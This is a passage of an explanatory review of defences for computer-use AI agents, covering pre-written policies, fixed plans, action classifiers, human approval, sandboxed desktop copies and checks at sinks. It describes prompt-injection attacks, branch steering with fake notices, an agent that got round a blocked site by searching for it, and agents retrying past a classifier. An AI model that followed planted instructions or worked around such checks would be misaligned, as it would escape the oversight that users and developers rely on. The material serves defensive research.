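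Other systems have a model write the policy while the agent is working. Gong and colleagues argue against this partly because the results vary. When they had a model write policies for the same functions several times, the policies' average similarity was only 0.76, where 1 means identical. Policies written in advance are the same for every user, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone.

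Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, and compared it with an agent that wrote and checked a policy before each action:

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeed without protection | With policies written during the task | With CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Programming interfaces | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | No figure | 1.00% | 0.11% |
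| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | No figure | 5.09% | 1.21% |

CSAgent reportedly blocks 99.36% of attacks. This figure is based on a geometric mean of attack success rates, which gives extra weight to the very low rate on AgentBench. With a plain average across the three benchmarks, CSAgent blocks 98.9%.

CSAgent reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33% on average. The reduction was largest on AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on information from email and the web, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. Under attack, the agent completed 35.48% of its AgentDojo tasks with CSAgent and 53.75% without it. Part of this loss occurred because the test ended a task at the first refusal instead of asking the user. Gong and colleagues report an average delay of 6.83%, but the delay was 48.46% on AgentDojo and below 5% on the phone and command-line benchmarks.

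The phone result is the most relevant to computer-use agents, but the test was fairly artificial. Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many CSAgent allowed. No attacker manipulated a screen, and none of the tests used a desktop. CSAgent blocked all the phone and command-line attacks after one round of corrections to its policies, but this is weak evidence that it would block attacks the corrections didn't anticipate.

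Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action if every risky function has a policy that covers all the necessary conditions, but they concede that complete and correct policies are unrealistic. Their check can fail because of a missing rule, just as a blocklist of keyboard shortcuts can fail because of a missing shortcut. When CSAgent has no entry for a function or purpose, it asks the user or has the agent plan again. A rule missing from an existing entry is more dangerous because CSAgent then allows actions the rule would have blocked.

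Applying this method to an ordinary desktop would also require cooperation from software companies. Analyzing graphical applications requires their source code, which a customer who runs an agent usually doesn't have. The checker would also have to find which control has keyboard focus, because a keystroke doesn't include coordinates.

### Fixing the whole plan in advance

Foerster and colleagues restrict the influence of untrusted text in the way the shop example calls for, by having one model write the complete plan before anything on the screen reaches it. The plan is a program, and most of its stages follow the same pattern:

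1. **Observe.** A separate perception model describes the screen or finds a control on it.
2. **Verify.** A model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "the login page is open", and returns true or false.
3. **Act.** The program follows the matching branch and carries out the clicks or keystrokes written there.

Planted text can't add a step to the finished program, so Foerster and colleagues describe the result as control-flow integrity, the same property that protects ordinary programs against return-oriented attacks.

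The planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see, so its programs are long, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches. Roughly half of the plan doesn't run in a given attempt. On one set of 60 tasks, the agent completed 35 within three attempts when the planning model followed the observe-verify-act pattern, compared with 11 when it had only generic instructions.

Foerster and colleagues say that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can tell which one did. Retrying is reasonable when changing a font but not when sending money, because a failed attempt might already have sent some.

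Their main objection to their own design is that an attacker can still influence which branch of the plan runs, which they call branch steering. Suppose the plan includes the step "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today". A supplier who puts a false overdue notice on the invoice can trigger the payment, even though every step of that branch comes from the trusted plan. The fake cookie notice that sent their agent to an attacker's website worked the same way.

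Foerster and colleagues tried to catch branch steering by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and by asking a second model, but attackers could evade both checks. Making the checks stricter produced more false alarms. Rules about data could help in systems whose tools have fixed meanings, such as `send_email`, but what a click does depends on the screen, so they expect any defence against branch steering in computer-use agents to be probabilistic.

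Even so, a fixed plan does restrict the agent, and a person or another program can read the plan before it runs and object to the payment step.

### Committing to one action at a time

A plan for the whole task fails when the agent meets a screen that the planning model didn't expect. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, describe an agent that commits to one action at a time, so each new decision can take the current screen into account. In their example, a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review tells the agent to paste it into the Title field. Secure-CUA handles the task as follows:

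1. The harness covers the review and any advertisements with labelled boxes.
2. A model looks at the covered screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program can ask questions about the covered areas, but it has to fix the type of each answer and what it will do with it.
3. An isolated model reads the review and returns its text.
4. The program produces an action: type this text into the Description field. The action contains a reference to the review, not its words.
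5. Another model finds the Description field on the covered screen, and the harness checks that the field accepts text.
6. The harness inserts the review's words and carries out the action.

Let *T* be the trusted part of the screen and *U* the untrusted part. The program consists of two functions, *g*, which extracts permitted information from *U*, and *f*, which turns it into an action:

action = *f*(*T*, *g*(*U*))

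The model chooses *f* and *g* without access to *U*. In the example, *g*(*U*) is the text of the review, and *f* always types it into the Description field. The review can therefore change only what the agent types. The agent's design meets the information-flow requirement, so no monitor has to detect a violation.

An agent can choose the right action and still click in the wrong place. In Foerster and colleagues' design, the model that finds controls receives the uncovered screen, and Choudhary and colleagues found that misleading content there could redirect a click. Secure-CUA therefore finds controls on the covered screen too. Choudhary and colleagues prove that if both protections hold at every step, they hold for any finite sequence of steps.

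They ran three versions of the agent on 400 website tasks, using three recent models and repeating each task five times:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 55.12% | about 141 seconds | about 375,000 |
| Plan fixed for the whole task | 13.17% | 408 seconds | 182,000 |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds | 414,000 |

Secure-CUA completed almost as many tasks on average as the ordinary agent, but took three times as long. Its completion rate ranged from 13.4 percentage points below the ordinary agent's with Claude Opus 5 on one site to 20.4 points above it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on another. The comparison with the fixed-plan agent is not quite fair, because that agent always used the older GPT-5 to write its plans.

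None of these runs included an attack, so the argument that Secure-CUA is secure depends on the proof, which assumes that the harness labels everything an attacker controls as untrusted. If a labelling rule mistakenly marks customer reviews as trusted, an instruction planted in a review reaches the model directly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for four websites. They haven't tested the design on a desktop, where the harness would need reliable labels for every application.

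The answers can also be false. If the program promotes a product whenever its reviews are positive, a dishonest reviewer can still get it promoted. The reviewer can influence only that decision, but this can be expensive if the decision involves a payment.

Both early-commitment designs protect a trustworthy planning model from untrustworthy text. They protect the user much less if the model pursues an aim the user doesn't share, because it could write a harmful program without any outside influence. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that a developer could check each program against a separate policy before it runs.

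### Reviewing actions with a model

Anthropic uses a language model, called a classifier, to review what Claude Code is about to do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. A fast check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders what the fast one blocked.

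| Test | Error | Fast check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its authority | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

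Anthropic has since improved the classifier. It blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in one study, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses.

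An agent that keeps trying can still get past a checker with a small error rate. If each dangerous command had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, which would reduce the agent's chance to 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Real attempts are not independent. The classifier would probably block the same command each time, but an agent can learn from a refusal and try something different.

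These error rates are for Claude Code, where most risky actions are commands. A command usually shows what it will do, but to judge a click, the classifier would also need the screenshot or a description of the control, and either could contain text written by an attacker. A classifier that reviews clicks therefore loses part of the isolation that protects Anthropic's classifier.

Models can judge an agent's behaviour on a screen fairly well after it has happened. In *Just Do It!?* (2026), a study of agents that pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or impossible, model judges agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. But those judges were scoring behaviour in a benchmark, while a checker has to decide before the agent clicks.

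Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested prompt injections on agents, including some that operated a browser through screenshots. With the review turned on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result mainly shows that those models resisted the attacks and shows very little about how much the review added.

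### Asking a person

People may be no better at this than models. In the study of 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic hired professional testers for a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

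The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that agents can work with fewer interruptions. But the test results are consistent with its data from real use, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading them.

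Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little in this study. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Together they would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who received only the doubtful cases might pay more attention, but the study didn't test this.

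Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully than individual requests. A plan is also easier to understand than a click because it describes a purpose, such as "Email the March figures to the accountant." A person asked to approve a left click at (512, 742) can't judge it unless the harness adds the name of the control and the window.

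Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode that combines approval of a plan with approval of individual actions. Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will visit, and the user approves or changes it. Claude then works within the plan but asks again before certain actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Other actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, are prohibited in every mode.

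This approach reduces the number of prompts, but it depends on Claude recognising which actions are sensitive. If a button labelled "Continue" completes a purchase, a checker that doesn't recognise the purchase will neither block the click nor ask the user. A person who approves a plan also can't foresee everything on the pages Claude will visit. Anthropic recommends that users monitor Claude closely and review what it does when the work involves money, messages or important files.

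### The gap between the check and the click

Even a correct judgment can be out of date by the time the click happens, because the screen can change while the model is deciding. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

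Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed during this gap. The changes were of three kinds:

- The layout moved. For example, an advertisement appeared where the agent was about to click.
- A value changed. The user had told the agent to buy a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent read it.
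- Something expired, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and most failed on all three. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates were the most vulnerable to a moving layout. Agents that selected a control by its identity in the page often avoided that error, because the click either reached the right control or failed. But they could still buy the $700 ticket, because the Buy button was in its expected place.

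The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is deciding. If it finds any, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second but doesn't remove it. The monitor also stops the agent for any recorded change, even one that doesn't affect the action, so it could interrupt often on a page that updates constantly, such as one with live prices.

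Xu compared screenshots and lists of open windows instead. In Xu's tests, this caught the changes made by other windows but missed almost all the invisible changes inside a web page. A desktop agent that uses a browser would therefore need both kinds of monitoring.

A slow check after the screenshot gives the page more time to change before the click, such as the minute a person might take to approve a payment. Secure-CUA's extra model calls also take time, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens across the defences it reviewed. The harness should therefore run the slow check first and a fast one last. For a payment, it could record the recipient and amount that the person approved, then read both again immediately before the click and refuse if either has changed.

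### Batched actions

When a model returns several actions at once, the check also has to cover screens that don't exist yet. Suppose an agent that may send email only with the user's approval asks for the following batch:

1. Click Reply.
2. Type a message.
3. Click at (820, 140).
4. Take a screenshot.

The Send button may not appear at (820, 140) until the first click opens the reply window. In that case, a checker that examines the whole batch at the start can't look up the button, and a person who approves the batch is approving a click on something they can't yet see. The model receives the screenshot only after the message has been sent.

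Confirming each action separately, as Anthropic recommends, avoids this. The harness can open the reply window, enter the text, and then identify the control at (820, 140) as Send. It can then show the user the finished message and its recipient.

If the user refuses, the harness can treat the refusal like a failed action. It returns an error for the click and marks every later action as not executed, so the model can replan. But the first two actions have already happened, so the message is still in the reply window, where a later click could send it. The harness may also need to discard the draft.

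Checking each action separately brings back the problem of harmless-looking steps that combine into a harmful sequence. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action for this reason. For a batch of clicks, the harness can first examine the whole sequence to see where it seems to lead, then check each step against the screen at that moment. This loses some of the speed that batches are meant to provide. The harness can limit the loss by reading the control's name from the accessibility interface instead of sending the model a new screenshot after every click.

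## Can limits be placed on the effect itself?

A limit can apply to the effect itself if every route to that effect passes through a checkpoint that can recognise the effect. The natural place for the checkpoint is the sink, the point where an effect becomes lasting, such as a file write, a payment or a sent message. A check there doesn't have to interpret clicks. For example, a mail server can refuse an agent's messages however the agent tried to send them.

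### Complete mediation

The idea dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object, with one door and a guard who checks everyone who wants to enter.

One of their examples is a computer's memory. A special register holds the start and length of the region a program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against that region. It checks only the final address, however the program computed it. Even a program built entirely from `mov` instructions, which are enough for any computation, can't reach memory outside its region. In terms of the cut condition, the check removes the last arrow on every route to memory outside the region, so nobody has to list the routes.

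Saltzer and Schroeder's "every" includes access during startup, recovery and maintenance. They also warn against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A mail server that checks newly written messages but not meeting replies or automatic forwarding does not meet this requirement.

The guard also needs a reliable way to tell whether a request comes from the agent or the user. A mail server can treat the two differently only if the agent has its own account.

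Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use won't reveal a gap, because people don't normally attempt improper access. They therefore recommend keeping mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line and refusing access by default.

### One permission across five interfaces

An agent can produce many effects in more than one way. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to grant read access to a particular code repository. The developer has put a check on the sharing dialog, but a command also grants access and writes to the same store without going through the check.

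They propose a protocol that ties all such routes to one sink. Suppose the agent uses the dialog to give a contractor, Dana, read access to the repository:

1. **Inventory.** Before the agent runs, the developer starts from the store that holds the repository's access list and works backwards to every way of changing it. These may include the dialog, a command, a programming interface, a script and a tool the model can call directly.
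2. **Cut.** Software draws the routes as a graph and checks that each one passes through the enforcement point. If the software deletes that point from the graph, no route should reach the store.
3. **Normalisation.** The system translates Dana's request into a standard description with ten fields, including the operation, the resource and the recipient. It fills in any defaults, so a command that grants write access unless told otherwise can't pass for a read-only request.
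4. **Ticket.** A policy compares the description with what the user has authorised and with the agent's earlier effects. If it allows the request, the system issues a ticket for this request through this dialog.
5. **Commit.** Immediately before the access list changes, the system translates the request again and compares it with the ticket. It also checks that the repository's name still refers to the same repository and that the authorisation hasn't expired.
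6. **Receipt.** The store returns a record of its state before and after the change. If no valid receipt arrives, the system reports the outcome as unknown instead of failed, so the agent doesn't repeat a change that may already have happened.

The agent can't use Dana's ticket on the command line. If it tries, the system cancels the ticket, and the agent has to request a new one for the command. The policy would lead to the same decision for both routes, but the command needs its own check because it may handle the details differently.

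The commit step also closes the gap between the check and the action, because the sink compares the current state with the ticket and makes the change in one indivisible operation. Checking the screen a second time can only shorten that gap.

Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message and granting access. Each family has five interfaces, which gives 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the surrounding software, for a total of 3,464 runs:

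| Scenario | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised request | 960 | All carried out |
| Unauthorised request | 960 | All refused |
| Unauthorised request moved to another interface | 768 | All refused |
| Ticket moved to another interface | 192 | Old ticket cancelled, then all carried out with a new one |
| State changed before the commit | 192 | All refused |
| Request from an unregistered interface | 192 | All refused |
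| Protected document read, then sent outside | 200 | Reading allowed, sending refused |

They also worked out how simpler designs would have handled the 1,732 scenarios. A check on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 33.3% of them. A single policy shared by all five interfaces was right in 83.1%, but it missed every moved ticket, every change of state and every case of reading followed by sending.

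The perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules. The tests used no AI model, and each request was a structured record with all ten fields supplied, so the system didn't have to work out what a click would do. The code and test records are private, so others can't repeat the tests.

The guarantee also covers only the routes the developer has declared. The 192 refused requests from unregistered interfaces all reached the checkpoint, but a forgotten command that writes straight to the store bypasses it, and the proofs don't cover that case. In another test, the software rejected 24 deliberately damaged inventories, some of which contained a route around the checkpoint. It could find those routes only because the inventories listed them.

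Zhu and Wang acknowledge this limit and advise developers to either turn command-line and script access into a fixed set of well-defined operations or leave it outside the protected system.

### Checking a browser agent's web requests

Whatever an agent clicks in a web page, the browser has to send a request to the website's server before anything changes there. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks those requests instead of the clicks.

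Limits on actions were not enough in an early experiment. An agent that was blocked from going directly to the website Hacker News searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

A request is much easier to interpret than a click. If the browser submits data to a particular GitLab address, for example, it is adding a new login key to the user's account, whichever button the agent pressed. ceLLMate uses this in four steps:

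1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's security-relevant requests and what each one does.
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for those requests, such as "allow viewing the cart" or "allow an order up to a chosen amount".
3. A language model reads the user's task and selects the fewest policies that will do. It doesn't read any web pages at this stage, so planted text can't influence it. The user confirms the selection.
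4. A browser extension intercepts each request and allows it only if the selected policies do.

To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, for example by deleting a project, stealing an access token or registering the attacker's login key. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. With 100 entries in the sitemap, ceLLMate slowed a series of page visits by 7.25%, from 13.93 to 14.94 seconds. With 300 entries, it slowed them by 15%.

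All 12 attacks needed requests that the policy prohibited, but an attacker could instead misuse a permitted request. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue can put a secret in the comment, and ceLLMate doesn't check what the comment says or whether planted text led the agent to write it. The protection also depends on the sitemap. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and ceLLMate adds no protection for actions missing from a sitemap.

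Some web traffic is difficult to check even with a sitemap. Many sites send live updates through WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and often carry data in a site-specific format. ceLLMate doesn't cover WebSockets. It also assumes that the agent can't leave the page to change the browser's settings or open local files.

The method is even harder to apply to a desktop because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, desktop programs and system dialogs have no common protocol where a checker could intercept everything. For example, a spreadsheet program sends no web request when it overwrites last year's accounts on the local disk.

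### Accounts, virtual machines and allowlists

Coarser limits, such as the virtual machine and domain allowlist that Anthropic recommends, don't need a sitemap or an inventory of commands, because operating systems and networks already enforce them.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account with no access to the payroll | Opening the payroll file in any program | Use anything the user shares with that account |
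| Read-only access to a folder | Changing or deleting its files | Disclose what they contain |
| Virtual machine | Changing files on the user's own computer | Use the machine's network connection and any account logged in there |
| Domain allowlist | Connecting to other sites | Send data to a permitted site |

Like the container without a network, these limits hold whatever actions the agent uses, unless the system that enforces them has a flaw.

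The last row of the table doesn't show a common weakness, which is that a permitted site usually contains pages that strangers control. Meng and colleagues assume that an attacker can't take over GitHub or Amazon but can write a GitHub issue or an Amazon review. An allowlist that includes GitHub therefore lets the attacker's instructions reach the agent, and the agent can post private data on the attacker's page. Allowlists also tend to grow, because sites depend on other sites. The sample policy for Amazon has to permit separate image servers and every address under one of its advertising domains.

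Stronger isolation also makes an agent less useful. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) observes that a separate computer contains the damage but cuts the agent off from the files and open programs the user is working with.

They also measured how much access tasks need. On an ordinary desktop, programs had access to more than 400 system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and over 100,000 files. In the OSWorld tasks they observed, people and agents used about a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

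TClone sets limits by recording which system calls, files and devices an application needs while a person operates it, then giving the agent's copy access to only those. The agent has no part in writing the list. But agents also use tools that people don't, such as Python scripts, so a list based on human use can block legitimate work. For tasks that install software or change system settings, the access needed varies too much for a standard list.

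Removing access to nearly all files protects the user's data more than removing three quarters of the system calls, since an agent that can't open the payroll can't change it with any system call. A list of allowed system calls resembles a list of allowed clicks and keystrokes, because the remaining quarter would normally still include the calls that write files and send data. Removing the other three quarters mainly makes the operating system harder to attack.

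### Working in a copy of the desktop

Another approach lets the agent do what it likes in a copy and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. This is the main purpose of TClone, which copies a running desktop with its open programs and unsaved work:

1. It briefly freezes the user's desktop and records which programs are running and how they are connected.
2. It recreates those programs in a new container. It doesn't copy their memory at once. Both desktops share the same data until one of them changes something, and only then does the system make a separate copy of that part. Files work similarly.
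3. The copy gets its own windows, pointer and clipboard, so the user can keep working in the original.
4. TClone closes the copy's connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two desktops as the same visitor. The copy has to connect again.
5. When the agent finishes, TClone discards the copy, returns it to an earlier point, or commits its changes to the user's desktop. If the user has changed the same files in the meantime, a policy or a person settles the conflict.

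An agent may need a fresh copy before each risky step, so speed matters. With 16 copies, TClone took about 10 seconds, while CRIU, an established tool for saving and restoring running programs, took more than 50. Whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with copies of a full virtual machine. TClone's 16 copies used about 9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for CRIU.

These tests measured time and memory, not how many harmful changes a user would catch before committing them. TClone also requires a modified Linux kernel and a desktop that runs inside containers from the start, so people can't simply install it on an ordinary Windows PC or Mac.

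A simpler version for agents that write code saves the state before each operation and restores it if something goes wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that this added 14.5% to the running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

Discarding a copy doesn't clear the model's context, so the agent could still type a confidential file it read there into the next copy.

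### Checking the result

Someone or something has to decide whether a copy is worth keeping, and damage can go unnoticed when the task is finished. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser whose history also includes other sites. An agent that deletes everything completes the task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

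OSGuard contains 45 tasks of this kind, adapted from OSWorld. Each keeps the original instruction but changes the files or settings to create a tempting shortcut that does damage. At the end, a script examines the state of the system, not the actions that produced it, to test whether the agent completed the task and left everything else as it should be. Depending on the task, the script compares file fingerprints with the originals, checks who can open a folder, or looks for copies of data in the wrong place.

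Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan chose only tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in the original form. They then ran the altered tasks with and without another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewing each action before it happened:

| Result | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 tasks (62.2%) | 28 tasks (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 tasks (37.8%) | 15 tasks (33.3%) |
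| Stopped after repeated refusals | Not applicable | 2 tasks (4.4%) |

The review made one harmful run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped one run that had been safe. The same reviewer had judged 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test, but did much worse on actions from the altered tasks. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The reviewing model had to predict damage from one action at a time, while the script could check for damage afterwards. If the agent had worked in a copy of the desktop, a developer could have used the script to decide whether to commit the changes. Neither Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan nor Huang and colleagues tested this combination, but it seems promising for jobs with a clear boundary. For example, a program could compare the copy with the original and reject the copy if any file outside the project folder has changed.

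A check of the final state can miss something that happened along the way. An agent could share a folder with a stranger, wait for the stranger to download it, and then stop sharing it. The folder's permissions would be the same at the end as at the start. To catch this, the developer needs a check at the moment of sharing.

### Effects that cannot be undone

A copy protects only what the system can restore. Huang and colleagues say that TClone doesn't roll back emails or online payments. If an agent tries five approaches in five copies and each sends the customer an email, the customer receives five, even if the user keeps only one copy.

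Whether an effect can be undone depends largely on who controls what changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect reversible if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. Deleting a local file can meet this test, but deleting one from another company's server or posting in a public channel does not.

Other actions fall in between, because a second action can make up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls these compensatable. If an agent rents a cloud server and the task then fails, restoring the local files won't stop the charges. As *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* notes, the system has to send the provider a separate command to shut the server down. Compensation may be incomplete, since the provider can still charge for the time used.

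An undo usually has to be prepared before the action is taken. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a way for several agents to share a system, gives the example of a deleted database, which cannot be rebuilt unless the tool saved its contents beforehand. Each tool in that design therefore has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. Tools that send external mail or make payments cannot be reversed, so the system holds them back until the agents ahead of them have committed their work.

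Few systems for long-running agents offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

For email and payments, the remaining options are to refuse them, ask a person or delay them. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving the state before every destructive action, still recommends human approval for irreversible effects outside the system. A delay can take less work, because nobody has to approve each message. If the mail server holds the agent's messages for an hour, the user can delete a bad one before it leaves. A delay also helps when there is no attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that a vague instruction is enough to make an agent send information to the wrong person.

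Delays don't suit every task. An agent that needs an answer from a supplier can't continue until its message has been sent. An agent buying a concert ticket may lose it while the payment is delayed. A user who wants these jobs done quickly has to accept some effects that can't be undone.

A system that offers an undo button should show which steps the button can't undo. The rollback dialog in *Task-State Governance* previews which steps it will restore and marks those it can't. Without this, a user might approve a risky task believing that everything in it can be undone.

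### Permitted effects that combine

Checking effects instead of clicks still leaves the problem of composition, because permitted effects can combine too. Meng and colleagues describe a policy that lets an agent place an order of up to $50. The agent could place two orders of $49 each. ceLLMate can count the orders and allow only one, but someone has to realise that the policy needs this limit.

Disclosure is a more serious case. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential report and to email a customer, but not to tell the customer what the report says. A check that looks at each effect separately would allow both steps.

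Zhu and Wang handle this by labelling what the agent reads. When the agent opens a confidential document, the system returns a reference marked "confidential". If the agent later includes that reference in a message to an outsider, the system adds disclosure to the request as a new effect and checks whether the user has authorised it. This worked in all 200 of their test runs, including those where the agent read through one interface and sent through another.

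The label is attached to the reference, though, so a report retyped from a screenshot loses its label, as does text retyped from a confidential window. Zhu and Wang say that the clipboard, screenshots, shared files and encoded text would each need their own rules.

Combined effects are less of a concern when the agent can't take one of the steps they require. An agent that can read the report but has no way to send anything outside can't disclose it, and this protection requires no labels. Splitting a job between two agents, one with the confidential files and one with the email account, protects the report in the same way as long as the first can't pass free text to the second.

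### Programs with no useful sink

On an ordinary desktop, the operating system can guard files and network connections but has little information about what the data in them means. When a spreadsheet program saves a workbook, the system receives a block of data to write. It can enforce "never change the payroll workbook", which is a rule about a file, but not "change only the March column", because nothing in the request identifies the column. To enforce the second rule, a checker would have to understand the file format and compare the old and new versions.

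The semantic gap that makes clicks hard to judge can therefore reappear at the sink, where the action takes effect. The gap is smallest when the program has a narrow, well-described interface, as banks and code-hosting services often do. Such a service can refuse a payment above $500 or a change to a protected project, whatever the agent did on the screen. If a program has no such interface, the user can choose between a coarse limit on the program's files and a less reliable check on the agent's clicks.

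The company that owns the service also has to cooperate. The sink has to issue the kind of receipt Zhu and Wang describe, so a customer can't add one to someone else's payment system. Website developers have to write and update ceLLMate's sitemaps, although Meng and colleagues think developers will do this to protect users.

### Saying which effects are wanted

Even a perfect checkpoint needs a rule to enforce. CSAgent's rules depend on predicting why a user might want an action, and limits on effects have a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language.

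ceLLMate leaves most of the translation to a model. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, with policies written in advance. The models selected exactly the right policies in 94 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. They were less reliable when they also had to extract details such as a spending limit. On shopping tasks, they got both right in 81 to 97% of cases.

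Some errors made the agent less useful, such as leaving out a policy the task required. Others gave it more power than it needed. For example, when a user wanted to put a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, the model selected permission to add items to the shopping cart. The user can correct the selection before it takes effect, but only if they notice the mistake. If the request doesn't name a website, as in "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no access.

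Structured rules can't settle this either. Zhu and Wang note that their protocol preserves what the user authorised but doesn't prove that the user understood it. If the user approves access for the wrong Dana, every ticket and receipt will still be valid.

Prohibitions are usually easier to write than complete descriptions of a good result. "Never send email" names one kind of effect, and a mail server can enforce it. "Tidy up my documents" permits thousands of changes, and the user may not know which ones are unwelcome until they notice a missing file.
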